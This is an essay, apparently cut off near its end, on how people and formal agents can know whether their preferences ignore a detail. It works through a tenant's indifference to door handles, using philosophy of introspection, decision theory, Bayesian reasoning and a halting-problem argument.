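# Knowing one's own preferences by introspection, and the evidence that a preference ignores details

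## Preference, introspection and what it means to ignore a detail

People rank the things that could happen to them, and they also have beliefs about their rankings. A tenant looking for a flat may want a short commute and a decent kitchen, and say that she does not care about the door handles. That remark expresses a belief about her own preferences, and the belief could be false. She might come to mind a kind of handle she has never had to use, or she might have minded the handles all along without noticing.

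She might look inward and find no feeling about handles, recall that she has never turned down a flat because of one, or reason that any handle will open a door. Each of these gives her some evidence that her preference ignores handles. How much depends on what a preference is and what introspection can reveal.

### Preference, choice, desire and feeling

A preference is a ranking of possible outcomes, and an agent is anyone or anything that has one. For the tenant, an outcome is a flat together with everything that living in it would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to an agent and compare one item with another. Wants don't have to be comparative, so the tenant can want a balcony and want a garden without ranking either above the other.

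Economists used to derive preference from pleasure, so that preferring a flat meant getting more pleasure from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and he took the ranking itself as basic. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. On his definition, anyone with the full record of the tenant's choices would know her preferences, and she could learn nothing more about them by introspection.

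Most economists did not follow Samuelson, and Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, explains why his proposal fails. Choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A tenant who wrongly believes that the flat she prefers has been taken will choose a worse one, and anyone who infers her preference from that choice will conclude that she prefers the worse flat. People also rank outcomes they never get to choose between. The first player in a two-person game cares which outcome the second player will pick, and game theorists need that ranking to explain the first player's move.

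An agent's choice can differ from her preference even when she reasons well. Schwarz's *Three kinds of preference* describes a case in which a highly reliable predictor has forecast which of three options an agent will take. Option A pays 5, 11 or 0 according to whether the forecast was A, B or C; option B pays 4, 10 or 10; option C pays 5, 10 or 9. As long as the agent gives the forecast "C" a probability above 1/11, B has a higher expected payoff than A, and she judges that taking B would be better than taking A. But as she leans towards an option, her beliefs about the forecast also change, and A is the only option her deliberation can settle on. An onlooker who sees her take A does not learn that she initially preferred B.

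An agent may also still care about a detail that no longer affects the choice. In *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measuring preferences over options with several features, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing an office. They ask him what he would accept in exchange for a longer commute and adjust the figures to match, until every office still on the list has a commute of 25 minutes. They then cross the commute off because it no longer distinguishes the offices, though the consultant still prefers a shorter one. Handles may never have swayed the tenant for the same reason, if the flats she could afford all had much the same ones.

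On Hausman's own account, a preference is a *total* comparative evaluation, covering everything the agent regards as relevant to choosing. This can include things that don't benefit her. In his example, Abigail prefers that one party regain the Senate while rightly believing that the result will not affect her interests. The tenant might likewise prefer handles from a workshop that treats its staff well, even though they would work just like any others.

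*The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) describes an agent as having an underlying stock of desires, wants and commitments, and treats preferences as a ranking that ideally tracks what the whole stock supports. The tenant may have no desire specifically about handles and still want a tasteful flat, and ugly handles make a flat less tasteful. So if she introspects and finds no desire about handles, she has not yet shown that handles make no difference to her ranking.

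Feelings and statements also differ from preferences. Someone choosing a flat may feel a pang of dislike when she touches a cold brass knob. That feeling lasts a moment, while her ranking of the flats persists even when she feels nothing, and she may dislike the touch of brass without ranking any flat lower for it. She may say "I don't care about the handles" because she means it or because she wants to seem easy to please.

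### What introspection can reach

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own current mental states that an observer cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept. The process must yield judgements about a mind and not directly about the outside world, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or a moment ago. Philosophers disagree over further conditions, such as whether introspection has to detect a state that was already there.

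People also learn a lot about themselves without introspection. A woman may conclude that she likes Thai food because she notices that she keeps driving across town for it, and a friend in the passenger seat could draw the same conclusion. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, illustrate the contrast with the difference between hearing a song in one's head and inferring that it must be playing there because one has been humming it. The tenant's memory that she never rejected a flat over its handles supports only the second kind of self-knowledge, inference from behavior. The letting office could have the same evidence, in better records.

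Introspection is limited to the present, and this limit matters in the tenant's case. A voter who imagines her candidate losing in November can find out by introspection what she feels now, but not that she will feel depressed if it happens. Similarly, the tenant standing in the hall can tell that the handle does not bother her now. To predict whether it will bother her after a winter of carrying shopping through that door, she needs to know something about handles.

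The size of a ranking also limits what introspection can show about it. Philosophers commonly hold that people can introspect attitudes such as desires and evaluations, as well as conscious experiences, though no major philosopher holds that people can introspect everything in the mind. But the tenant's ranking covers an enormous number of flats, and she can call up only a few at once. If she pictures two and feels no pull towards either, she has learned something about those two, but her claim about the handles covers every flat in the ranking.

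### A formal definition

A detail is a feature of an outcome that can vary while its other features stay the same. Let d stand for the handles and x for everything else about the flat. A utility function U gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes higher in the ranking and equal numbers for ties. The preference ignores the detail, or is insensitive to it, if

U(x, d) = U(x, d′) for every setting x of the other features and every pair of values d and d′.

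The equality means that changing only the handles never changes how a flat ranks, whatever the rest of the flat is like. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any other function that keeps the same order represents the same preference, and the equality holds for it too.

The words "for every x" do most of the work. Suppose that brass handles clash with a new kitchen, and that in an old kitchen nothing matches anyway, so one more oddity does no harm. The tenant's utilities might then be these:

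| Kitchen | Steel handles | Brass handles |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 4 |
| New | 8 | 7 |

A tenant who has seen only old kitchens will correctly find that the handles make no difference to her there. If she concludes that she does not care about handles at all, she is wrong, and the mistake can lead her to choose the wrong flat. She prefers the new kitchen with steel handles to a rival flat that she ranks at 7.5, but she prefers that rival to the same kitchen with brass handles. Her choices among these four flats would not reveal the mistake if every choice were between an old kitchen and a new one, because she would take the new one whatever its handles.

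Bouyssou and Pirlot state a condition under which one row of the table would be enough. A preference is *independent* for a feature if it orders the values of that feature in the same way at every setting of the others. Given independence, a tie between steel and brass in an old kitchen guarantees a tie in a new one. They report that their field almost universally assumes independence, but warn that it fails easily. For example, most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. A common reply is that such failures come from a poor choice of features. An analyst could replace "brass or steel" with "handles that match the kitchen or do not" and partly restore independence. This is sensible, but only someone who had already discovered that handles interact with kitchens would think of doing it.

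They also call an attribute *essential* if, for at least one setting of the other attributes, changing it alone makes one outcome strictly better than another. A single pair of flats can therefore refute the tenant's claim, but a single tie can't establish it, because the attribute could still matter at other settings.

Much of the experimental work measures attribute weights, which are simpler than the whole function U. An attribute weight is a number for how strongly one feature of the options influences a choice. Morris and colleagues had people choose between rental homes that varied in size, kitchen quality, nearby traffic and other features. A person's reported weight is the one she says she used, and her fitted weight is the one a statistical model estimates from her choices.

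A weight of zero does not show that a preference ignores the feature. The table could be changed so that brass handles add one point to an old kitchen and subtract one point from a new one. A researcher who then fits a single weight for handles, across equal numbers of old and new kitchens, will get a figure close to zero, although the handles matter in every flat.

Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to find weights by asking whether one feature is "more important" than another. The model they favour adds up a separate value for each feature, and a feature's importance is reflected only in how much the agent values a change from one level of it to another. The tenant who calls handles unimportant is probably thinking of a change from steel to brass, not of a handle that comes off in her hand.

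### Five states behind "I don't mind"

Suppose somebody offers the tenant the same flat with either steel or brass handles, and she answers "I don't mind". At least five different states could explain her answer.

She may be indifferent, meaning she ranks the two outcomes as exactly equal. Indifference is recognizable because any improvement to one outcome, even a euro off the rent, makes her prefer it. The formal definition requires indifference at every setting x, not just in the flat she is standing in.

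Two options may also differ in value by too little for an agent to tell. Her difference threshold is the smallest difference in value that she can register when comparing two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so someone who likes unsweetened coffee will call every adjacent pair equal. Yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. If equality is transitive (when one cup equals a second and the second equals a third, the first equals the third), the adjacent cups cannot all be equal, because then the first and last cups would be equal too. Differences below the threshold can be detected when enough of them add up to a preference that she can feel.

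Thoma describes a series of this sort in which the fixtures of a flat change from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful. "Tasteful" is a vague word, and it is plausible that replacing one ornate golden door handle can never turn a flat from tacky to tasteful. If the tenant simply wants a tasteful flat, her desire does not distinguish between neighbours in the series, so looking more closely would reveal no hidden difference in value between them. The series as a whole still matters to her, and to rank the flats consistently she must strictly prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the series. On one reading that Thoma offers, she picks that point arbitrarily. She can therefore truthfully report that no single handle matters to her desire, but she would be wrong to infer that the fixtures as a whole do not matter.

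A more ordinary possibility is that she has not noticed the detail. She may have looked only at the rooms, or seen the handles without considering that a smooth round knob, for example, is hard to turn with wet hands. If someone points out the difference and its consequences, her answer changes, whereas an indifferent tenant's would not.

A preference can also be incomplete, meaning that it ranks neither of two outcomes above the other and does not rank them equal. Perhaps brass looks better and steel turns more easily, and the tenant's attitudes don't settle how much looks should count against ease. Thoma argues that this is different from indifference. Suppose the tenant is choosing between a small flat close to nature and flats of many sizes in a block that is nearer to work but far from any greenery. If she were indifferent between the small flat and a medium one in the block, and liked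 more space, there would have to be an exact size above which she preferred the block. An agent whose trade-offs are unsettled has no such size, only a range of sizes over which her attitudes don't settle which flat is better. Unlike the indifferent tenant, she may still be unable to rank two options after one is slightly improved.

Hausman regards such gaps as normal. He holds that incomplete preferences are still preferences, and that a complete ranking of everything is an idealisation that real people never meet. But gaps complicate the formal definition, because no utility function of the kind above can represent a ranking that has them. The definition then has to refer to the ranking itself, requiring that (x, d) and (x, d′) tie with each other and compare in the same way with every other outcome. A tenant who can never rank brass against steel fails that test, even if she doesn't strictly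 prefer one to the other in any flat.

Finally, she may have a preference that she has not yet worked out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts gaps in a ranking by how they can close. Some can close in only one way, because the agent already has a complete ranking and can discover it by observation, introspection or inference. Others could close in several ways, and nothing determines which. Some cannot close at all, as when a person is unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If the tenant has merely not worked out her preference, the gap is of the first kind, and she should reach the same answer each time she thinks it over on separate days. If her answer changes with her last bad commute, or with the pictures on the wall of the letting office, that suggests she is forming the ranking as she goes.

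More thought can also change a ranking instead of revealing it. An agent's reflective preference is the one she would endorse after learning and thinking more, and it may differ from her present one. A tenant who now minds brass handles might decide after more thought that this is snobbery and stop minding them. Her present preference would then be sensitive to the handles, while her reflective preference would ignore them.

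### Details of the outcome and details of the agent

People use nearly the same words to make another claim, that although a person's preferences depend in some way on her brain, most of the brain's fine physical detail probably makes no difference to them. If one atom in the tenant's head were moved, she would presumably rank flats as before. This claim is about which preference she has, whereas her remark about the handles is about what that preference ranks. The two are easy to confuse, since participants in the online forum debate that posed the question about introspection made claims of both sorts.

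We can distinguish the two conditions with some notation. Let s be the agent's physical state and Uₛ her utility function in that state. Her preference ignores the handles if, with s held fixed, Uₛ(x, d) = Uₛ(x, d′) for every x and every pair of handles d and d′. Her preference does not depend on a fine physical detail of her brain if Uₛ and Uₛ′ represent the same ranking whenever s and s′ differ only in that detail.

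Neither claim implies the other. The tenant's ranking may survive the loss of any single atom and still put steel handles above brass ones in every new kitchen. A tenant who ranks flats by rent alone ignores the handles, even if she would have ranked flats by size but for a tiny accident in the growth of her brain. Testing whether she ignores the handles requires varying them and seeing whether her ranking changes.

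## Philosophical accounts of how people know what they want

If someone asks the tenant whether she wants a balcony, she will usually answer at once. She might be looking inward at the desire, looking outward at what is good about balconies, inferring the desire from evidence such as her feelings, or forming it as she answers. Philosophers have defended each of these explanations, but mostly for single desires that a person has. Byrne's *Knowing What I Want*, for example, deals with wanting and sets preference aside. The tenant's remark about handles is about a whole ranking, and she claims that something makes no difference to it, so each account needs some extending before it applies.

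### Looking inward

John Locke thought that people perceive the workings of their own minds by something like a sense. In 1968 David Armstrong proposed a more mechanical version, an internal scanner. On this view a desire is a state of the person, and the scanner detects that state and causes a belief that the desire is there. Each scanner can detect states in only one mind, which explains why the tenant, unlike the letting agent, can learn about her desires this way.

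To conclude from this "I do not care about the handles", the tenant must also assume that the scanner would have detected any desire she had about them. Philosophers call a state self-intimating if merely having it is enough for knowing that one has it, and few now think that mental states in general are like this. Byrne gives the example of Pam, who cannot recall her new officemate's name until it comes back to her on the train home. She believes all along that his name is Andy, since otherwise nothing would explain why she later remembers it, but she cannot report the belief while the name is on the tip of her tongue. A search for a desire could fail in the same way.

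The nature of desire raises a deeper problem for inner observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) sets out an argument that Paul Boghossian published in 1989. On standard views, part of wanting a quiet flat is being disposed to do whatever one believes will get it. That disposition is a matter of how the desire relates to beliefs and actions, but observing a desire seems to show only what it is like in itself, just as looking at a lump of sugar doesn't show that it is soluble.

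One reply is that people can recognise a thing without seeing the relations that make it what it is. A child knows her uncle by his face, without observing that he is her mother's brother. This reply is reasonable for a familiar desire with a familiar feeling, such as thirst. It helps less with a preference between two handles that the tenant has never compared, because she has had no chance to learn what that preference feels like, if it feels like anything.

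A pain is easier to find than a preference because it is happening now and it hurts. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, leaves open whether desires have any felt quality, and notes that if some have none, nobody can find those by their feel. A current thought is easier still to find, since some thoughts about one's own thinking are true just because one has them. Anyone who thinks "I am now thinking that writing requires concentration" is thereby thinking it. But the tenant's thinking that she does not care about handles does not make her ranking ignore them. Most of that ranking consists of how she would compare outcomes she has never considered. She need not have any present feeling or thought that corresponds to her preference about a flat she will first hear of next year, with a kind of latch she has never seen. All she need have now is whatever would lead her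 to rank that flat when the time came.

Even sensations can escape notice when they are faint. Timothy Williamson imagines someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up gradually until noon. At some moment she is barely cold and correctly believes that she feels cold. A moment later she feels almost the same, but the belief would now be false. Williamson concludes that the earlier belief was too precarious to count as knowledge. Critics answer that his argument applies only to marginal cases, and that someone who is freezing knows it. They may well be right, but any feeling the tenant has about the handles is probably marginal.

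### Looking outward

Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that a person wondering whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about the world rather than her own mind. Philosophers call this method transparent because she looks through the belief to what it is about. Byrne turns it into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Someone who reasons from p already believes p, so the rule leads her to a true belief about herself.

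Byrne argues that we should expect people to know all their mental states by the same method. If people learned about their beliefs by reasoning about the world but about their sensations by using an internal scanner, someone's scanner could break while her knowledge of her beliefs stayed intact. She would then have to infer that her shin itched from noticing that she was scratching it, and there seem to be no such people.

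For desires, Alex Byrne proposes the rule "if φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ", where φing stands for any action. He argues that people can judge whether an option is desirable (pleasant, say, or excellent) by attending to the option, and that what they judge desirable mostly matches what they want, so someone who uses the rule will mostly be right. He rejects a version with "best" in place of "desirable", since a diner who slightly prefers the Indian restaurant across the street can also want to go to the sushi bar across town. Another diner, who dislikes both cuisines and his companion, can see that going to the Indian restaurant is the best of his bad options without wanting to go.

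Richard Moran's version, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), gives the person a more active role. She asks what is worth wanting, and by answering that question she makes up her mind what to want. If she learns of a desire in another way, such as from her therapist, Moran regards her as estranged from it. Webber (2016) objects that this model can apply to desires only if people already have some other way of knowing what they desire.

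Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, argues that people can desire something without judging it valuable, or judge something valuable without desiring it, and that they know when they do. She can tell that she wants to watch another episode of a crime drama although she sees no value in it. She also judges that having children in a loving home would be valuable, but finds no desire in herself to have them.

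Byrne had anticipated part of this. He describes lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bicycle ride by the river would be delightful but not wanting to go. He says he does not apply his rule in this case because he knows that he intends to stay and that staying has nothing to recommend it. Ashwell replies that this does not cover the case of having children, since she thinks the childless life she intends to lead is a good one. She also thinks Byrne's explanation gets the order wrong. If staying has nothing to recommend it, his only reason for deciding to stay is that he does not want to ride, so he must know what he wants before he knows what he intends.

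Roche defends the outward method by requiring people to judge whether something is desirable overall. Learning the tuba would be good in some respects and bad in more, so he judges it undesirable overall and correctly concludes that he does not want to learn. Perhaps someone on the sofa likewise judges that cycling is undesirable overall. When desire and judgement really do differ, Roche thinks that people rely on other evidence. A smoker who has decided to quit can tell that he wants a cigarette because images of cigarettes keep filling his mind. Roche can therefore keep the outward method for ordinary cases, but he has to accept that people learn about some of their desires by inference. He also admits that he has no conclusive proof that desires and judgements match often enough.

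In the tenant's case, the outward question is whether any handle is better than another. Byrne adds a rule for absent desires: if you judge an option undesirable, conclude that you do not want it. That rule does not help her, because she can be indifferent to brass handles without thinking them undesirable. She needs something more like "if no handle is better than any other, in any flat, believe that you do not care about handles". She at least knows how to investigate that condition, for example by trying to turn a smooth round knob with wet hands at a hardware shop, or by asking a friend who knows about door fittings.

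The tenant also has to distinguish having no opinion about the handles from judging them equally good. Ashwell notes that someone who has no idea whether there will be a third world war can correctly deny believing that there will be one. Having no opinion is enough to lack the belief. The tenant may also have no opinion on whether brass or steel is better, and she might naturally report this as not caring. But a preference that ignores handles ranks the two flats equally, and she has not yet ranked them.

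Ashwell's own proposal is that people know their desires from how valuable things *appear* to them, which can differ from how valuable they judge those things to be. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and another glass of wine can look attractive to someone who judges that it would be a mistake. The proposal fits the tenant standing in the hall, to whom neither handle looks especially appealing. But it requires desires to affect how things appear, as Ashwell acknowledges, and a weak preference might not affect how the handles look to the tenant. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that Moran, Byrne and Ashwell each either fail to explain adequately why people have authority about their own desires or propose a method that is not really outward-looking.

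### Inferring a desire from its effects

Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a woman called Katherine who is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She starts to notice herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn as she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, and feeling something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying to herself that she wants another child and waits to see whether the thought settles. It may not, and she may notice that every child she imagines is just like the one she has, and decide that what she really wants is to have him all over again.

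Lawlor's account rests on the claim that desires cause characteristic feelings and imaginings. Katherine can notice these and ask what best explains them. Two signs suggest that she has found the right answer. The desire should explain why she keeps imagining these scenes, and accepting it should change what she imagines, so that she stops wondering whether she wants a child and starts wondering how to manage it. Neither sign is conclusive, since some people will find a way to live with any answer just to settle the question.

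Other philosophers give inference a larger role. Peter Carruthers accepts that people have direct access to inner speech and mental images, but thinks they must interpret these to learn what they believe or want, much as they interpret other people. Roche groups Quassim Cassam with Carruthers. *What Do You Really Want?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, uses Katherine to illustrate "substantial" self-knowledge, such as knowledge of one's values and fundamental desires, and contrasts it with knowledge of more mundane facts about oneself. Knowing that no handle would ever matter is much harder than knowing that one would like a cup of tea, even though handles are a mundane subject.

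In *Rational Causes*, Grüne rejects introspection as a method for attributing preferences and treats preferences as theoretical concepts that social scientists use to explain and predict behaviour. He holds that behaviour reveals only how an agent ranks concrete options. To learn how the agent ranks more abstract features, social scientists must combine these rankings with a model of the agent's causal beliefs. On that view, the tenant's claim about handles in general is a theoretical conclusion for which her concrete choices are evidence.

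Moran objects that a person who learns of her own desire by inference is alienated from it, as if she had learned about someone else's. Lawlor replies that Moran conflates knowing what one wants with knowing *what to want*. Someone can sensibly ask whether she really wants a thing without asking whether she should want it.

Marcus makes a similar objection in *Knowing what you Want*, a forthcoming chapter. In the chapter's example, Issa is hungry but unsure what for, so she asks her roommate Rudy. He tells her that she wants ice cream, because whenever she asks this question and eats anything else, she regrets it. Issa may now know that she wants ice cream, but she goes to the freezer on Rudy's advice, unlike someone who wakes in the night craving ice cream. Marcus thinks that inference cannot give people the kind of knowledge they need to act from a desire, and that they ordinarily have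 this knowledge through the pleasure they take in imagining what they want.

He may be right about acting from a desire, but the tenant only needs to know whether her belief about the handles is true, and evidence like Rudy's is good for that. Rudy has seen Issa eat various foods and noted how she felt afterwards. Few people have comparable records about door handles.

Marcus also explains how imagined pleasure can mislead. A man might pursue marriage with a film star and realise only later that he had wanted to marry the girl next door, because the pleasure he gets differs from what he anticipated. The tenant may feel equally calm when she imagines brass and steel, then find that one of them irritates her every day. But Marcus's account covers only desires about one's own enjoyment, so comparing imagined pleasures would not reveal a preference based on how the workshop treats its staff.

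### When finding nothing is evidence

One simple test Lawlor mentions is to propose a trip to the beach and see how one reacts. A cool reaction suggests that one does not want to go, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the test was to reveal a desire if there was one.

Suppose that before searching, the tenant thinks it equally likely that handles matter to her and that they do not. If they do not matter, her search finds nothing. If they do matter, it has some probability q of showing this. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing raises the probability that handles do not matter from 1/2 to

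1/(2 − q).

A glance at the hall door might have a q of 0.1, which would raise her confidence that she has no desire from 50% to about 53%. A search with a q of 0.9 would raise it to about 91%. So finding no desire is always some evidence that there is none, as long as the search had any chance of success, but the evidence can be very weak.

Byrne's sofa example is a search with a high q. He knows that he has no desire to go cycling because the bicycle is ready, the sun is shining and he has no reason to stay on the sofa, yet he does not get up. Almost any desire to ride would have got him up. The tenant could set up a similar test by asking for a free choice of handles in a flat she has already taken, where no other consideration competes. That she remembers never rejecting a flat over its handles is much weaker evidence, because the rent or the commute could have outweighed a slight preference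 every time.

Her q also depends on what she thinks about while she searches. If she would care about handles only in a new kitchen, or only when she has wet hands or heavy bags, a search that leaves out those situations cannot find the preference. Wanting a particular answer also lowers q. Lawlor notes that some people find not knowing what they want so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they give.

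It would help to know how reliably the tenant can detect her preferences by introspection. Alvin Goldman calls this the problem of calibration, and compares introspection to a scientific instrument whose range of reliability someone has to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is hard because we can only check the results of introspection against each other and against other evidence, and philosophers disagree about how much weight the other evidence deserves. The tenant can still make a rough check. Suppose she once paid to replace some ugly light switches and would do it again. If she now introspects and finds no feeling about light switches, her failure to find one about handles is weak evidence that she has none. A study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which the encyclopedia recounts, gives another reason for caution, because shoppers denied an influence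 on their choice of stockings that the researchers had detected.

### Questions that create the preference

So far the tenant has been searching for an existing preference, but asking the question may partly create the preference. Byrne says that in his restaurant example, he had no desire to go to the Indian restaurant until his companion asked, and he then formed one by weighing the options. Philosophers call an account constitutive if it makes a person's judgement about her state part of what puts her in that state.

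On this account, the tenant would have no settled ranking of the handles when she is asked. She would form one while answering, and because it then guides her thoughts and choices, it would be as much her preference as any other. Her answer would therefore be correct, though it would not report anything that was true beforehand. Under the stricter definitions, this would not count as introspection.

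Charles Taylor defends a view of this kind about emotions, and it extends to desires because he thinks they are bound up with emotions. Someone who is ashamed may want her pride back, and this desire makes sense only to people who understand shame. Sydney Shoemaker connects desire to self-knowledge differently. He argues that a rational person who wants something will say yes to "Shall I give you this?", and that if she also has the concept of desire, she needs nothing more to know that she wants it. Lawlor replies that rationality and a grasp of concepts are not enough. If somebody offered to give Katherine another child, she would have to attend to the feelings and images that the offer provoked before she could answer.

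Katherine's experience also counts against the idea that her answer creates the desire. She feels that she either wants another child or doesn't, and that it is important to find out which. Taylor can accommodate some of this, because he thinks that redescribing an emotion can change it only if the new description strikes the person as right. But if some descriptions strike a person as wrong, then something about her state existed before she described it. People probably discover some of their preferences and form others when somebody asks, and many answers probably involve both.

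The tenant might mean "I don't care about the handles" as a decision, and keep to it when choosing a flat. The decision would still cover only what she had in mind when she made it. On a constitutive account, the decision could make her remark true of the handles she considered, but not of every possible handle.

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong wants an AI system to be able to estimate what humans prefer. He points out that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but can bring many others to mind when prompted. He defines a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as an email or a friend's question, that would cause someone to think about some situations and judge one better than another. He wants to capture the judgements that all such interventions would produce if each were the first in some period, such as a week. That condition is meant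 to limit how much the questioning changes the person.

Armstrong calls the more usual questions zero-step hypotheticals. A one-step hypothetical raises an issue that the person has not considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a tribe of them. For the tenant, "Do you like brass?" is probably a zero-step question, while "Would you mind a handle you had to lift instead of turn?" may be a one-step question.

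When a reader asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to vary with phrasing and timing, and so to contradict each other more often than answers to usual questions do, but not to be random. So anyone questioning the tenant should vary both the wording and the day. She may rank steel first when the question mentions grip and brass first when it mentions looks. If she finds the two equal whatever the wording, she more likely ranked them equally before she was asked.

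Only one question can come first, so once the tenant has thought about grip, nobody can find out what she would have said about looks beforehand. Armstrong recognises that he is describing an idealised object that can only be estimated. He also represents each judgement by a *partial* function, which assigns a number to some pairs of situations and nothing to others. If the tenant has never compared any handles, the function has no value for them, but her remark amounts to saying that the value is zero.

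### Experiences of a new kind

Much of this assumes that the tenant can imagine the outcomes she is ranking. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes cannot. Her examples include tasting a durian for the first time, having a first child and becoming a vampire. People often try to choose by asking what each option would be like for them. But a person has to have some experiences to know what they are like, so she cannot work out beforehand how much she will value them. Some experiences also change what she cares about, so even if she could foresee her later preferences, she would have to decide whether to choose by those or by her present ones. Katherine is better placed than a woman considering a first child, because she remembers what it is like to hold a newborn.

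One objection is that she could ask people who have had the experience. Paul replies that evidence about other people does not tell a particular person how she herself will respond, and that if she defers to it, she is no longer choosing from her own point of view. This seems too strong as a general rule. A person can know that she would rather keep her hand without ever having lost one, and reports from people who resemble her are surely some evidence about her. But Paul's argument gives people reason to be less confident about their preferences as the outcomes become less like anything they have experienced.

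The tenant has used hundreds of ordinary door handles and can guess what a new design would be like, so these hardly raise the problem. But her claim covers any flat and any condition she might live in, including old age with severe arthritis in both hands. If she has never had weak or painful hands, she may be unable to imagine what using a stiff round knob several times a day would be like. A neighbour with arthritis could tell her more about whether to care than she could learn by introspection.

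## What code, behaviour and a limited number of comparisons can prove

The tenant can call up only a small part of her ranking at a time, whereas a program that picks flats for a housing company could have its whole utility function in its source code. The program could read every line of that code, so it would not need to search for faint feelings about handles, but it might still be unable to find out whether its preference ignores handles.

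### An agent that can read its own code

Vladimir Nesov, a participant in forum debates about how to define preference formally, argues that an agent may not know everything about its own preference even when that preference is completely specified and never changes. According to a comment in the forum thread *controlling constant programs*, formal agents can learn something new about their own preference only by resolving logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. For example, someone who can do long division may not know whether 1,000,003 is prime. The answer is fixed, and she can work it out without any new facts about the world.

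Likewise, an agent that works out a consequence of its utility function changes its beliefs but not its preferences. The distinction is less clear for people, whose preferences are not stored separately from their moods and memories.

Nesov compares this to running a computer program. The source code determines whether the program will ever stop, but someone can run it for years without changing the code and still not know whether it will stop. A small construction turns the comparison into a proof.

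Let P be any program that needs no input. Let each outcome have two features, a whole number n and a detail d that is either present or absent. For the flat-picking agent, n could be the length of the lease in days, and d could be brass handles. Define

U(n, d) = 1 if d is present and P halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise.

The agent can always calculate U by running P for n steps and checking whether it has halted. When d is absent, U is always 0. When d is present, U is 1 if P halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. If P halts after a million steps, for example, d matters in every outcome where n is a million or more. If P never halts, U is 0 in every outcome. The preference therefore ignores d exactly when P never halts.

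Anyone with a general procedure that could correctly tell from the code of any utility function whether it ignores a given detail could also find out whether any program halts, by putting that program in place of P and asking about d. But Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can do this for every program. Given a perfect halting checker, one could write a program that takes another program's text, uses the checker to test whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When this program is run on its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way. So there is no general procedure for recognising that a preference ignores a detail, and this limit applies to the agent as much as to anyone else who has its code.

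If d matters, the agent can find out by trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until U changes. If it does not, the search never ends, and no finite number of ties proves that d is irrelevant.

Two problems in number theory show how long the uncertainty can last. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that four fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. If P searches for a counterexample and halts when it finds one, someone testing small values of n by hand would have found only ties for nearly two centuries. But the detail did matter, since Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer in 1966 that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. If P instead searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, the detail never matters, but nobody could have been sure of that before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

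Wiles's proof also illustrates that the limit applies to general procedures. An agent may well be able to prove, often easily, that its own preference ignores a particular detail. If the code for U never reads the entry for handles, the preference ignores handles. The preference can also ignore handles when the code does read the entry, since the code might add a point for brass and later subtract it. A designer who wanted an agent to know its own preference could also give it a utility function simple enough to analyse.

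The construction depends on n having no upper limit. If outcomes consist of exactly 40 yes-or-no details, the agent can settle the question by checking every case. To test one detail, it has to compare the outcomes with and without that detail for every setting of the other 39, which makes 2³⁹ pairs, or about 550 billion. A computer making a million comparisons a second would finish in a little over six days. A tenant comparing one pair a second without stopping would need about 17,000 years. Each additional detail doubles the number of pairs, and with 100 details the computer would need more than a million times the age of the universe.

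A clever agent could often take a shortcut, but not always. Let F be any condition on the other 39 details, and let U be 1 if d is present and F holds, and 0 otherwise. This preference ignores d exactly when no setting of the 39 details meets F. Deciding whether any setting meets a condition is the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. But one pair is enough if the agent knows that its preference has the independence that Bouyssou and Pirlot describe, so that the rest of the flat never affects how it orders the handles.

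### Complete knowledge of behaviour

Nobody has the tenant's source code. Suppose instead that an observer knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation, including situations that will never arise. On Samuelson's definition of preference as choice, the observer would have nothing left to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much would remain unsettled if she might be irrational. (This is Stuart Armstrong, who also proposed the one-step hypotheticals.)

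A person can be described as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner contains all her good reasoning and all her biases, and it turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what she does in every situation. A pair fits her actual policy π if p(R) = π.

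For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any preference.

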